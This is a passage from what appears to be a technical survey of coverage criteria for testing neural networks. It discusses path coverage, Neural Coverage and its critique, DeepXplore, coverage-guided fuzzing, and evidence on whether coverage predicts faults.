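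Their method starts with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, a technique for explaining a network's answer. It distributes the output for the chosen label backwards, layer by layer, so that the relevance scores in each layer add up to that output. Neurons with positive scores supported the label, and those with negative scores counted against it.

Suppose the output for "dog" is 10, and the five neurons of one layer have relevance scores of 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1. The tester selects neurons from the highest score downwards until their scores add up to more than a chosen share of the output. With a share of 0.7, the first two neurons are enough, since 5 + 3 exceeds 7. With a share of 0.9, the third is also needed. The neurons selected in all the layers form the input's *critical decision path*, which is a set of neurons for each layer rather than a chain of connections.

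Xie and colleagues extract a path for every training input and sort the paths for each label into up to seven clusters. For the label "cat", one cluster might contain paths mostly from yellow cats and another mostly from brown ones. They then build a typical path for each cluster from the neurons that appear in more than a set share of the cluster's paths.

A new input's path is then compared, layer by layer, with every typical path for the label that the network chose. The similarity is the number of neurons the two paths share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the input's path has neurons 1, 2 and 5 in a layer and the typical path has neurons 1, 2 and 3, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. As with surprise coverage, the tester divides the range of similarity into buckets:

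structure-based path coverage = (number of buckets that at least one test reaches) / (labels × clusters per label × layers × buckets per layer)

Ten labels, four clusters per label, five layers and the 200 buckets that Xie and colleagues use give 40,000 targets, many of which no test can reach. In a layer of ten neurons, the similarity can take at most 32 values above zero, so tests can reach at most 32 of the 200 buckets. A low score may therefore be due more to small layers than to missing tests.

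A second version, activation-based path coverage, also accounts for the strength of the activations. For each cluster, the software finds the training input whose path is most like the new input's. It then measures the distance between the two inputs' activations along the typical path and assigns that distance to a bucket.

To check that the paths matter, Xie and colleagues set the outputs of the critical neurons to zero and counted how often the network's answer changed. They then did the same with all the other neurons. With a share of 0.8, they found:

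| Data and network | Neurons on the path, average per layer | Answers changed without the path | Answers changed without the other neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, five-layer network | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 27.2% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 13.3% | 100% | 1.5% |
| House numbers, AlexNet | 29.6% | 100% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet (ten classes), VGG16 | 51.9% | 99.8% | 13.9% |

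The last column is good evidence that the paths capture much of what determines an answer. On CIFAR-10, VGG16 gave almost all the same answers with about 87% of its neurons switched off. This is partly because of how the path is selected, since the neurons outside it include those that counted against the chosen label. On ImageNet, the path also included about half the network, so it was much less specific.

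Xie and colleagues report that their criteria distinguish between test sets of equal size that contain different numbers of natural errors, and that test suites with very uneven outputs score lower. Path coverage seems best suited to a classifier whose developers want to relate missing coverage to particular decisions. The developers need the training data and must choose the relevance share, the number of clusters and the number of buckets.

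### Neural Coverage and its eight requirements

Yuan and colleagues wanted to avoid such choices. They presented NLC in 2023 at ICSE, a software engineering conference, together with eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

1. It should describe a neuron's continuous output precisely.
2. It should preferably measure correlations between neurons.
3. It should analyse how the outputs in a layer are distributed.
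4. It should consider how dense that distribution is, because sparse regions may correspond to rare behaviour.
5. It should be able to use knowledge from the training data.
6. It should allow calculation with matrices, which graphics processors perform quickly.
7. It should be easy to update when new tests arrive.
8. It should preferably have no settings for the tester to choose.

Thresholds and buckets conflict with the first and last requirements. NLC uses variance and covariance instead. The variance of a neuron is the average squared difference between its activations and their mean. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their activations' differences from their respective means. It is positive if the two activations tend to rise together, and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls.

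NLC of a layer = (sum of the absolute values of all variances and covariances) / (number of neurons)²

The sum includes each covariance twice, once for each order of the two neurons. The NLC of the network is the sum of its layers' values.

The pictures of the face, the car and the clown illustrate the formula. The last suite below completes the set by adding a picture that activates both neurons at only 0.1.

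| Test suite | Variance of each neuron | Covariance | NLC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face and car | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| Face, car and clown | 0.142 | −0.071 | 0.107 |
| Face, car, clown and the last picture | 0.16 | 0 | 0.08 |

NLC gives the suite with all four combinations of high and low activations half the score of the suite with two. It adds the absolute covariances, so the score is higher when neurons vary together, whether in the same direction or in opposite directions. In this example, NLC ranks the suites the wrong way round, because the clown is the new pattern the tester was looking for.

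In their 2026 critique of NLC, Kim and colleagues identify a related problem. Two layers of three neurons can have the same variances and the same NLC even if neuron 2 varies with both other neurons in the first layer, while only neurons 1 and 3 vary together in the second. They suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume of the distribution. For the three suites in the table, the determinant rises with each new combination, from 0 to 0.015 to 0.026.

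The determinant is slower to compute, and it is zero if any neuron in the layer never varies or if the suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons. A suite of 1,000 tests would therefore score zero on every layer with 1,000 or more neurons.

Adding up the layers also makes NLC close to a measure of the last layer alone, although its designers wanted it to include every layer. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of NLC in every case they examined, and they recommend reporting a separate score for each layer.

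### Whether NLC is a coverage criterion

Two of the critique's authors, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, also developed surprise adequacy, so they have a competing criterion of their own. Their main argument is nevertheless easy to check by hand. They maintain that a coverage criterion must have three properties, none of which appears among the eight requirements:

- *Monotonicity*: adding a test never lowers the score.
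- *Order independence*: the same tests give the same score in any order.
- *Boundedness*: the score has a known maximum.

Suppose a neuron produces activations of +10 and −10 on two tests. The mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100) / 2 = 100. If the tester adds two tests with activations of +5 and −5, the mean is still 0, but the variance falls to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5. The larger suite's score is 37.5% lower, even though it contains every test in the smaller one and may add an important boundary case.

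Yuan and colleagues deal with this by updating the score only when it rises and discarding tests that would lower it. The result then depends on the order:

| Order of the tests | Score after the first two | Score after all four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +10, −10, then +5, −5 | 100 | 100 (the last two are discarded) |
| +5, −5, then +10, −10 | 25 | 62.5 |

Kim and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. They computed NLC for the same test images in 20 random orders on each of three networks, and compared the highest and lowest scores:

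| Network | Largest drop on CIFAR-10 | Largest drop on ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNet V2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

These figures compare the extremes of 20 runs, so two random orders will usually differ by less. Fixing the order makes a suite's score repeatable, but two different suites have no common order, so comparisons between them can still depend on the orders chosen. A tester who finds that one suite scores 5% higher than another on ImageNet should shuffle and rescore both several times before drawing a conclusion.

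NLC has no maximum, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing. A neuron coverage of 60% leaves 40% of the neurons as possible targets, even if some of them are unreachable, but an NLC of 3 doesn't correspond to any list of remaining targets.

Yuan and colleagues anticipated this last objection. According to Kim and colleagues, the NLC paper argues that coverage of neural networks isn't directly comparable to coverage of programs, and that developers should simply try to make NLC as high as possible. Kim and colleagues also accept a good reason for avoiding thresholds, which is that thresholds artificially divide a neuron's continuous output.

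Surprise adequacy has no upper limit either. Kim and colleagues don't count it as a coverage criterion until the tester has set a bound and divided the range into buckets. A bucket stays covered once a test has reached it, so surprise coverage never falls as tests are added and doesn't depend on their order. However, the bound and the buckets are arbitrary choices of the kind that Yuan and colleagues wanted to eliminate.

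A single measure might keep some of the advantages of both. Kim and colleagues suggest that a measure based on volume could be continuous, monotonic and independent of order. For a single neuron, this could be the distance between its lowest and highest activations. The distance is 20 for the tests at +10 and −10, and remains 20 when the tester adds +5 and −5, in either order. With thousands of neurons, the corresponding volume would be much harder to compute, and it would still have no natural maximum.

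NLC measures spread, like the variance of people's heights, which doesn't always rise when another person joins the group. I think Kim and colleagues are right that it isn't a coverage criterion in the usual sense. It can still help developers compare test suites of the same size on the same model, but they can't use it to track progress towards complete testing.

### Ranking test suites by assumed diversity

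To support NLC, Yuan and colleagues ranked test suites in advance and checked which criteria reproduced the ranking. One suite contained 10,000 real images. Two others contained noisy copies of 100 of those images, with 10,000 copies in one suite and 100,000 in the other. They assumed that the real images were the most diverse, followed by the larger and then the smaller set of copies, and that a good criterion should score them in that order.

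Kim and colleagues object that diversity depends on how one measures it. Two images can look almost identical to a person but produce very different activations. A diverse suite can also have low coverage if it contains mostly unusual cases and few ordinary ones.

One counterexample compares histograms of neuron activations, using a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions. Noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images differed from the full test set by 0.000059 on average. When all 100 images came from one cluster of similar images, the difference was 0.0114, nearly 200 times as large. A suite of noisy copies can therefore closely resemble the full test set by this measure, but the result can depend heavily on which images are copied.

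I find this part of the critique less convincing than the arithmetic. A set of 100 pictures isn't as varied as a set of 10,000 just because their average histograms are similar, and most testers would still prefer the real images. But the example shows that the ranking is an assumption, and that a criterion shouldn't count as better merely because it agrees with that ranking.

A second ranking compared test suites by their ability to reveal faults. Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 test images with adversarial methods, keeping only changes that left the network's answer the same. They assumed that this suite was weaker than the full test set of 10,000 images, but it scored lower only on NLC. Kim and colleagues reply that such changes move images closer to the point where the network's answer would change, which may make the images more useful as tests.

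The check used 101 *mutants*, versions of a network into which a tool had deliberately introduced faults. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of them, and a set of altered images exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that altered images are better tests, but it doesn't support the assumption that they are worse.

Kim and colleagues propose comparing criteria on a series of test suites, each made by adding tests to the previous one. Each suite is then at least as strong as the one before it, so nobody has to judge which of two unrelated suites is more diverse. They also recommend testing criteria against real or planted faults.

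### NLC as a search signal

Kim and colleagues do accept that NLC can be useful for guiding automated test generation, and they describe Yuan and colleagues' experiments on this as properly designed. In those experiments, a program repeatedly altered inputs and used NLC to decide which ones to pursue. Yuan and colleagues report that this exposed more varied and higher-quality errors than other criteria did. This kind of *coverage-guided testing* has become a central approach in the field, according to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025).

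The missing properties matter less in a search. The program only has to check whether a new input raises the current score, so it doesn't need a maximum. If the order in which it generates inputs affects which ones it keeps, the tester can run the search several times and combine the results. A continuous score has an advantage in a search because it can register changes too small to move any neuron across a threshold.

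A program that keeps only inputs that raise NLC will tend to favour extreme activations, mostly in the last layer, and may miss new combinations of moderate ones. It would discard the tests at +5 and −5 after running those at +10 and −10, and the clown after the face and the car. Testers who use NLC this way should check every generated input for failures before discarding it, and could scale the layers so that the last one doesn't dominate the score.

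## Generating inputs that raise coverage

A coverage score can also guide a search for new tests. DeepXplore, built by Pei and colleagues, alters ordinary inputs until several networks produce conflicting outputs, and it favours alterations that activate neurons no earlier test has activated. Fuzzers such as TensorFuzz and DeepHunter instead alter inputs at random and keep those that raise coverage. Tools of both kinds find many failures, but experiments published between 2019 and 2022 gave little reason to think that coverage helped find them.

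### DeepXplore's algorithm

Suppose three networks sort pictures into cars and faces. The tester supplies some unlabelled pictures, called *seeds*, and a target for neuron coverage. DeepXplore then works as follows:

1. Take a seed to which all three networks give the same label, such as "car".
2. Choose one network at random. The search will try to change this network's answer while the other two keep theirs.
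3. Choose a neuron that no saved test has activated.
4. Change the picture slightly, in the direction that raises the objective below.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the chosen network's label differs from the others'.
6. Save the picture as a test, record which neurons it activates, and go on to the next seed.
7. Stop when the saved tests reach the coverage target.

objective = (sum of the other networks' probabilities for the original label) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's probability for that label) + λ₂ × (activation of the chosen neuron)

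The weight λ₁ determines how much the search cares about changing one network's answer compared with preserving the others'. The weight λ₂ determines how much coverage counts. Pei and colleagues mostly set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 0.1. With those weights, a successful search might look like this, if the neuron stays the same throughout:

| Picture | Network A, "car" | Network B, "car" | Chosen network, "car" | Neuron | Objective |
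| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| After several steps | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 1.36 |

The chosen network now gives "face" a probability of 0.70, so the networks disagree and DeepXplore saves the picture. The objective has risen by 0.59, and the neuron contributed only 0.04 of that. With λ₂ at 1, the neuron would have contributed 0.40.

Step 4 uses *gradient ascent*. The gradient has one number per pixel, which is the rate at which the objective rises as that pixel gets brighter. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Pei and colleagues report that computing a prediction and a gradient for VGG-16, a large image classifier, takes about 120 milliseconds per image, compared with up to seven days to train the network.

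The method uses the networks as oracles for one another, so nobody has to label the images. This works badly when the networks are too similar. Pei and colleagues trained two copies of LeNet-1, the 52-neuron digit classifier, on data that differed by a single image, and the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the training data differed by 10,000 images, the search took 257 steps on average to find one. The method may therefore be of little use for comparing successive versions of the same model.

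The coverage term influences how the search moves from the seed, but only disagreement between the networks ends the search. DeepXplore saves a picture as soon as the networks disagree about it, even if the chosen neuron is still inactive. A picture that activates many new neurons doesn't count towards the target unless the networks disagree about it.

### Keeping the inputs realistic

If gradient ascent could change every pixel freely, it would tend to produce faint noise that no camera would record. DeepXplore therefore edits the gradient before each step. For images, Pei and colleagues tried three rules:

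- *Lighting*: every pixel gets brighter or darker by the same amount.
- *Occlusion*: only the pixels inside one small rectangle change, as if something were blocking part of the lens.
- *Dirt*: several tiny patches get darker, and nothing gets brighter.

For Android apps, DeepXplore adds entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. It does not remove entries or change the code, so the app should keep working. In one case, the classifiers labeled malware as harmless after DeepXplore added entries that included permission to make phone calls.

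Apart from a set of illustrations, all the image experiments used only the lighting rule, which changes only the brightness of each seed. A tester could find much the same pictures by trying a few dozen brightness levels on each seed, without computing gradients or measuring coverage. The failures are still real, as the picture of the car steering into the guardrail shows.

### Full coverage in seven seconds

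DeepXplore found disagreements on all fifteen networks. The table gives the number from 2,000 seeds per network, and the time that DeepXplore took in a separate experiment to reach 100% neuron coverage:

| Data | Disagreements, by network | Seconds to 100% coverage, by network | Seeds used for 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 1,073, 1,968, 827 | 6.6, 6.8, 7.6 | 9 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,969, 1,976, 1,996 | 43.6, 45.3, 42.7 | 35 |
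| Driving video | 1,720, 1,866, 1,930 | 11.7, 12.3, 9.8 | 12 |
| PDF files | 1,103, 789, 1,253 | 31.1, 29.7, 23.2 | 6 |
| Android apps | 2,000, 2,000, 2,000 | 180.2, 196.4, 152.9 | 16 |

The disagreements total 24,470. For the digits, photographs and driving video, the 100% figure excludes the fully connected layers, a large omission. The standard LeNet-5 design has fully connected layers of 120 and 84 neurons, which would be 204 of the 268 neurons Pei and colleagues count in it.

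DeepXplore reached full coverage for the digits from nine seed images, each showing a single digit, so the seeds lacked at least one of the ten classes the network is meant to recognise. The experiment apparently used the researchers' default threshold of 0. If so, full coverage means only that each counted neuron produced a positive output at least once.

The target also makes a poor stopping rule. A search that stops after nine seeds finds only a handful of disagreements, but the longer run on LeNet-5 found 827. A tester could raise the threshold to make the target harder to reach, but at higher thresholds, more of the uncovered neurons may be ones that no realistic input can activate.

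With a set of images 1% the size of the original test set, DeepXplore covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random test images and 33.2% more than the same number of adversarial images. Pei and colleagues also added 100 DeepXplore images, labelled by majority vote among the networks, to the training data of three digit classifiers. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than it did with 100 random or adversarial images. But neither result separates the effect of the coverage term from that of the search for disagreements.

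### What the coverage term added

One experiment does separate them. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 2,000 digit seeds with λ₂ at 0, which switches the coverage term off, and again with λ₂ at 1. They did this three times, measuring coverage at a threshold of 0.25:

| Run | Coverage, off → on | Disagreements, off → on | Average distance from seed, off → on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
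| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

With the coverage term on, DeepXplore found 10 to 14% fewer disagreements. Coverage rose by a little over one percentage point, which would be about six neurons across all three digit classifiers. The distance from the seed, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, rose by 19%, 30% and 7%.

Pei and colleagues regard this as a success. They call the distance "diversity" and conclude that even a small gain in coverage can make tests much more diverse. They expected fewer disagreements because the search now targets different kinds of failure instead of collecting many with the same root cause. They also correctly point out that the number of disagreements is a poor measure of quality.

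But the distance compares each generated picture with its own seed, not with the other generated pictures, so it doesn't measure diversity in the usual sense. A hundred identical pictures would get a high score if they were all far from the seed. If this experiment followed the lighting rule, as the paper says its image experiments did, a greater distance means only that the search brightened or darkened the digits more.

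Disagreements may also have fallen because the coverage term pulls the picture in a direction unrelated to changing a network's answer. The picture then has to change more before the networks disagree, and some searches never find a disagreement. Almost any unrelated second goal could have the same two effects. A run with λ₂ at 1 and a random direction in place of the neuron would have tested this, but the experiment didn't include one.

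The timings fit this explanation. Pei and colleagues measured how long DeepXplore took to find its first disagreement at four values of λ₂:

| Data | λ₂ = 0.5 | λ₂ = 1 | λ₂ = 2 | λ₂ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 0.19 s | 0.22 s | 0.23 s | 0.26 s |
| Photographs | 1.55 s | 1.60 s | 1.62 s | 1.85 s |
| Driving video | 0.56 s | 0.61 s | 0.67 s | 0.74 s |
| PDF files | 0.09 s | 0.15 s | 0.21 s | 0.25 s |
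| Android apps | 6.14 s | 6.75 s | 6.82 s | 6.83 s |

The search got slower on every dataset each time the weight on coverage went up. Pei and colleagues conclude that 0.5 tends to be the best weight, but it's the lowest in the table, so a lower weight, or zero, might have been faster still.

The 776 disagreements may have come from more faults than the 871 did, but nobody counted the faults. In another experiment, Pei and colleagues planted a known fault by relabelling nines as ones, but they didn't use it to compare searches with and without coverage.

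### Fuzzing without gradients

DeepXplore needs gradients and at least two networks for the same task. Jin and colleagues describe several successors that relax one requirement or the other. DLFuzz needs only one network because it compares that network's outputs for the original and altered inputs. DeepTest applies basic image transformations to pictures of roads and uses neuron coverage to guide which transformations it chooses. TensorFuzz and DeepHunter use *coverage-guided fuzzing*, which software testers had already developed for ordinary programs.

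A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of randomly altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer also keeps a queue of promising inputs:

1. Take an input from the queue and alter it at random.
2. Run the program on the result and record what it covers.
3. If the output is wrong, save the input as a failure.
4. If the input reaches something new, add it to the queue. Otherwise, discard it.

In the bus fare example, the queue might start with a passenger aged 35. Changing the age to 70 runs the same lines, so the fuzzer discards that input. Changing it to 101 runs line 4, so the fuzzer adds that input to the queue and later tries ages near 101. If the fuzzer also checks for negative fares, it has found the fault.

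For a neural network, new coverage might be a neuron that crosses its threshold for the first time, a KMNC section that no earlier input reached, or a set of activations far enough from all the stored ones. TensorFuzz looks for errors that occur only on rare inputs. DeepHunter uses the criteria that Ma and colleagues proposed in *DeepGauge*, such as KMNC and boundary coverage.

DeepHunter, as described in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020), can change an image's contrast or brightness, add blur or noise, or shift, scale, shear or rotate the image. It discards the result if any pixel has changed by more than a set limit, so that the original label should still apply. Such a limit makes sense for changes in brightness but less so for changes in position. Shifting a black-and-white digit by one pixel turns some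 pixels from black to white, the largest change possible, yet the digit is as legible as before.

The coverage criterion determines which inputs the fuzzer keeps in its queue. With neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, a few inputs can cover every neuron, and the fuzzer then discards every later input. With top-k patterns on a large network, almost every image produces a new pattern, so the fuzzer keeps nearly everything. In both cases the search is close to altering inputs at random, because coverage can guide a fuzzer only if new states are neither too common nor too rare.

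A fuzzer's failures don't show that coverage helped find them, since random alterations also produce failures. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) was early to raise this objection. Its preliminary experiments found adversarial inputs spread throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural inputs were very sparse. If adversarial inputs are that widespread, any search that moves away from natural inputs will find them. The paper therefore attributes the reported success of high-coverage testing to the search for adversarial inputs rather than to coverage.

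### Making coverage the goal

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the objection in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by adding a coverage goal to two standard adversarial attacks that already worked without one. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) repeatedly changes an image in the direction that increases the network's error, keeping the total change within a fixed limit after each step. The *Carlini–Wagner* attack (CW) looks for the smallest change that makes the network make a mistake.

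They added a term to both attacks to reward even activation across the neurons in a layer. If a few neurons are very active and the rest are inactive, the term favors changes to the image that activate the inactive ones. They varied the term's weight from 0 to 100,000 and altered suites of 100 images, each of which started with equal numbers of every label. In total they made 2,095 suites for eight networks, which read digits, classified small photographs or predicted steering angles.

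The term usually raised coverage, with an average gain of 17% of the original score at a threshold of 0.2. But greater evenness doesn't always mean higher coverage, and on one driving network, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 fell by 16% on average.

As the weight on the term increased, the attacks fooled the networks less often:

| Weight on the coverage term | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
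| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

This result resembles DeepXplore's ablation, where the coverage term also reduced the number of failures. It has the same weakness, because an unrelated goal with a weight of 100,000 would presumably have hurt the attacks as well. The table does show that pursuing coverage hurts the attacks, noticeably even at a weight of 1.

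Harel-Canada and colleagues then calculated how coverage correlated with three properties of the suites. The first was the share of images on which the network erred. They also measured how natural the images looked and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the labels. For each property they made 64 comparisons:

| Property | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
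| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues found no consistent correlation between coverage and the number of defects detected. Their conclusion that higher coverage leads to fewer defects detected is stronger than these results support. Most of the correlations were weak, and the averages for the different thresholds ranged from −0.38 to 0.10, with all but one within 0.10 of zero. On ResNet56, a photograph classifier, most of the correlations were moderately positive, between 0.5 and 0.6, but on DenseNet121, another photograph classifier, one was −0.83. The sign depends on the network, the attack and the threshold, so a tester who doesn't know it in advance can't rely on coverage to find failures, but the results don't show that raising coverage reliably does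 harm. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say they have shown a lack of correlation and don't claim that neuron coverage is useless.

The evidence on naturalness is more consistent. The researchers used two automatic measures from work on image generators. The *Inception Score* is high if a separate image classifier confidently assigns each picture to one label and the set as a whole includes many labels. The *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) compares the distributions of such a classifier's internal activations on two sets of pictures, so a low distance from the original pictures indicates realism.

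Neither measure uses human judgement. An adversarial change that a person can't see may still disturb the classifier used to compute the measure, so a picture that looks normal could score as unnatural. FID is also unreliable for small sets, and each suite had only 100 images. But 44 negative results out of 64 are hard to explain by noise alone, and they agree with what Yan and colleagues found using other methods.

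For the spread of answers, the researchers borrowed *Pielou's evenness* from ecology, where it describes how equally a habitat's animals are divided among its species:

evenness = −(sum of *p* × ln *p* over all labels) / ln(number of labels)

Here *p* is the share of images that receive a given label. If a network spreads its answers equally over ten labels, evenness is 1. If half the answers are "dog" and the rest are spread equally over the other nine labels, it is 0.78. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that some labels go with higher coverage to begin with, so a search for coverage pushes images towards those labels. The resulting suite may test a few of the network's answers many times and others hardly at all. The evenness result is the least consistent of the three, since only a third of the correlations were negative.

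The experiment may make coverage look worse than it is, because coverage is a property of a whole test suite but the added term acts on each image separately. A face and a red car together cover the neurons "Nose" and "Red", and neither picture is unusual. The term would instead push the face towards activating "Red" and the car towards activating "Nose", which makes strange pictures more likely than they need to be. DeepXplore's method, which looks for neurons that no earlier test has activated, is closer to what a tester wants.

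### Comparing coverage-guided tests with gradient attacks

In a 2020 study, Yan and colleagues compared existing coverage-guided methods, including DeepXplore and DeepHunter, with the PGD and CW attacks on eight models and three datasets. The coverage-guided methods found adversarial inputs, but usually made larger changes that people could see. The most effective adversarial inputs didn't necessarily raise coverage.

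Yan and colleagues compare the more heavily altered images to program inputs that violate a precondition. The fare program's precondition is that age is not negative. If a tester enters −5 and gets a normal fare, the program is arguably wrong, but no real passenger will have that age.

The comparison is fair for images damaged beyond recognition, but less fair for some other large changes. DeepHunter can rotate a photograph, and a slightly tilted photograph looks natural even though most of its pixels have changed. PGD, which can't rotate images, makes tiny changes that no camera would produce. The difference in size is therefore at least partly due to the alterations each method may use. To isolate the effect of coverage, one would have to run DeepHunter's alterations with and without the coverage feedback.

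The study's results on retraining are more useful to a developer. Yan and colleagues retrained models on the failures that each kind of method had found, then attacked them again:

| Retrained on | Tested with coverage-guided inputs | Tested with gradient attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage-guided inputs | More robust to the same method | Not robust |
| PGD inputs | Not more robust | More robust to PGD |

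Neither kind of test can therefore replace the other. Showing that a model fixed with PGD now withstands PGD doesn't show that it can handle blurred or tilted pictures, and vice versa.

Yan and colleagues also found no monotonic relation between the coverage of a model's training data and the model's accuracy on adversarial inputs, their measure of its quality. They suggest that a network's behaviour may depend on the whole distribution of activations rather than on which individual neurons are on or off.

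Yang and colleagues (2022) repeated these experiments in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, adding a larger model, a dataset with higher-resolution images and more ways of generating tests. They also changed the retraining procedure to resemble development practice more closely. They confirmed that coverage-driven methods were less effective than gradient-based ones, both at uncovering defects and at making models more robust.

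Yang and colleagues then examined why gradient-based retraining doesn't repair the defects that coverage-driven methods find. Yan and colleagues had attributed this to the different ways the methods change inputs. Gradient attacks can only use differentiable changes, whereas a fuzzer can use any change. Yang and colleagues restricted the coverage-driven methods to changes that gradient attacks can use. Gradient-based retraining still didn't repair the defects, so the type of change can't be the whole explanation.

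This is the best argument from these experiments for coverage-driven generation, because a method that finds fewer failures can still be worth running if it finds ones that the stronger method leaves in place. But it doesn't yet show that coverage itself helps. Unlike a gradient attack, a fuzzer also makes random alterations and doesn't search directly for the nearest error. Random alterations without coverage feedback might find the same defects.

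### Why the search drifts away from natural inputs

Ordinary test images quickly activate the neurons that respond to common things, so adding more of these images soon stops raising coverage. A search can then raise it only by finding inputs that activate the other neurons. As coverage approaches 100%, activating the remaining neurons is likely to take stranger and stranger inputs.

Some criteria favour unrealistic inputs by definition. Boundary coverage counts only activations outside the range that the training data produced, so a search that maximises it looks for inputs unlike the training data. Most such inputs are unrealistic images rather than rare scenes that could actually occur.

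Gradients make the drift worse. Suppose a neuron normally responds to noses. A person who wanted to activate it would find a picture of a face, but gradient ascent changes whichever pixels raise the activation fastest. Those changes may produce a faint pattern that the neuron happens to respond to, rather than a nose. The neuron counts as covered either way, so a test suite can cover it without containing any noses.

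Constraints such as DeepXplore's lighting rule prevent this, but they also limit how much coverage the search can add. Changing the brightness of a picture of a car, for example, cannot turn the car into a different object. A tester who wants realistic inputs that activate new neurons may do better to collect new pictures, or search a large unlabelled set, than to keep altering the same seeds.

How much failures on unnatural inputs matter depends on what the tester is worried about. Attackers will submit files to a malware detector that no ordinary user would create, so those are the relevant inputs for testing it. For a driving network, a failure in low sun is more urgent than one that requires a precise pattern of noise. Harel-Canada and colleagues recommend that test generators aim for defects, naturalness and varied output together, since raising coverage doesn't ensure any of the three.

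### Other signals to guide the search

Several teams responded by looking for a better signal than coverage. In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) reason that a test is useful when it helps developers fix the program. A programmer can fix an ordinary program once a test reveals the bug, but developers usually fix a neural network by retraining it, so a test is only as useful as the improvement gained by retraining on it.

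Their fuzzer therefore uses the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces. One version simply prefers altered inputs with a higher loss. But some seeds reach a high loss much more easily than others, so another version asks whether the search has found the worst input in a seed's neighbourhood:

first-order loss = (maximum allowed change) × (length of the loss gradient at the altered input)

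If this value is close to zero, no small further change will raise the loss much, and the search around that seed has probably converged. A value near zero doesn't guarantee convergence, because the gradient is also close to zero wherever the loss is flat, including on inputs that the network classifies correctly with high confidence.

Wang and colleagues report that retraining on such tests raised robustness by 67.02%, which was 50.65% more than the competing method DeepGini achieved. They define robustness as accuracy under gradient attacks such as PGD. Loss-guided tests are closely related to those attacks, so the results of Yan and colleagues give reason to expect a large improvement on this measure and to doubt that it extends to blurred or rotated pictures.

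Jin and colleagues also count neurons, but only those that strongly affect the loss. They add small random changes to an input and estimate how much each neuron is responsible for the resulting change in loss, using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. A neuron's share is the average difference that switching it off makes across many different groups of neurons. Neurons with a large share are called "excitable", and the search tries to activate as many of them as possible.

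They report finding about 1.2 times as many errors from adversarial inputs as the best competing methods, and about five times as many from polluted training data. The modest advantage on adversarial inputs is expected, since the method selects neurons by their effect on the loss and then looks for inputs that disturb it. The result on polluted data is more interesting because the fault lies in the training, not in how the tester altered the input.

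Researchers still use coverage-guided generation despite this criticism. *Fuzzing the brain* applied it to neurostimulation in 2025, and Kim and colleagues accepted Neural Coverage (NLC) as a search signal in 2026. The evidence against neuron coverage comes mainly from image networks that are small by today's standards, so developers can't use it to predict how a newer criterion will perform on a current model. Language models also require a different kind of search, because a prompt consists of separate tokens and can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can.

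A developer can check whether coverage feedback helps by running the same generator with the feedback on and off. Both runs should use the same seeds, alterations and number of calls to the model. The comparison is most informative if the developer plants a few known faults and counts how many each run exposes, because a thousand variations on a single picture could inflate a simple count of failures.

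## Checking whether coverage predicts faults

To check whether coverage predicts faults, researchers draw many test suites from one pool without altering the inputs. They measure each suite's coverage, count the failures or faults it reveals, and calculate whether suites with higher coverage reveal more. This is more direct than an experiment that searches for inputs with higher coverage, which changes the inputs along with the coverage score and so can't easily show whether high coverage goes with more faults. Most of the correlations found by comparing suites from one pool are weak, and some are negative.

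### Correlating coverage with failures

Suppose a tester draws five suites of 100 images each from a large labelled collection and runs them through a classifier:

| Suite | Coverage | Failures | Coverage rank | Failure rank | Squared difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 62% | 7 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 65% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 70% | 9 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 71% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

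A *rank correlation* measures how closely the two rankings agree. The most common one is Spearman's:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

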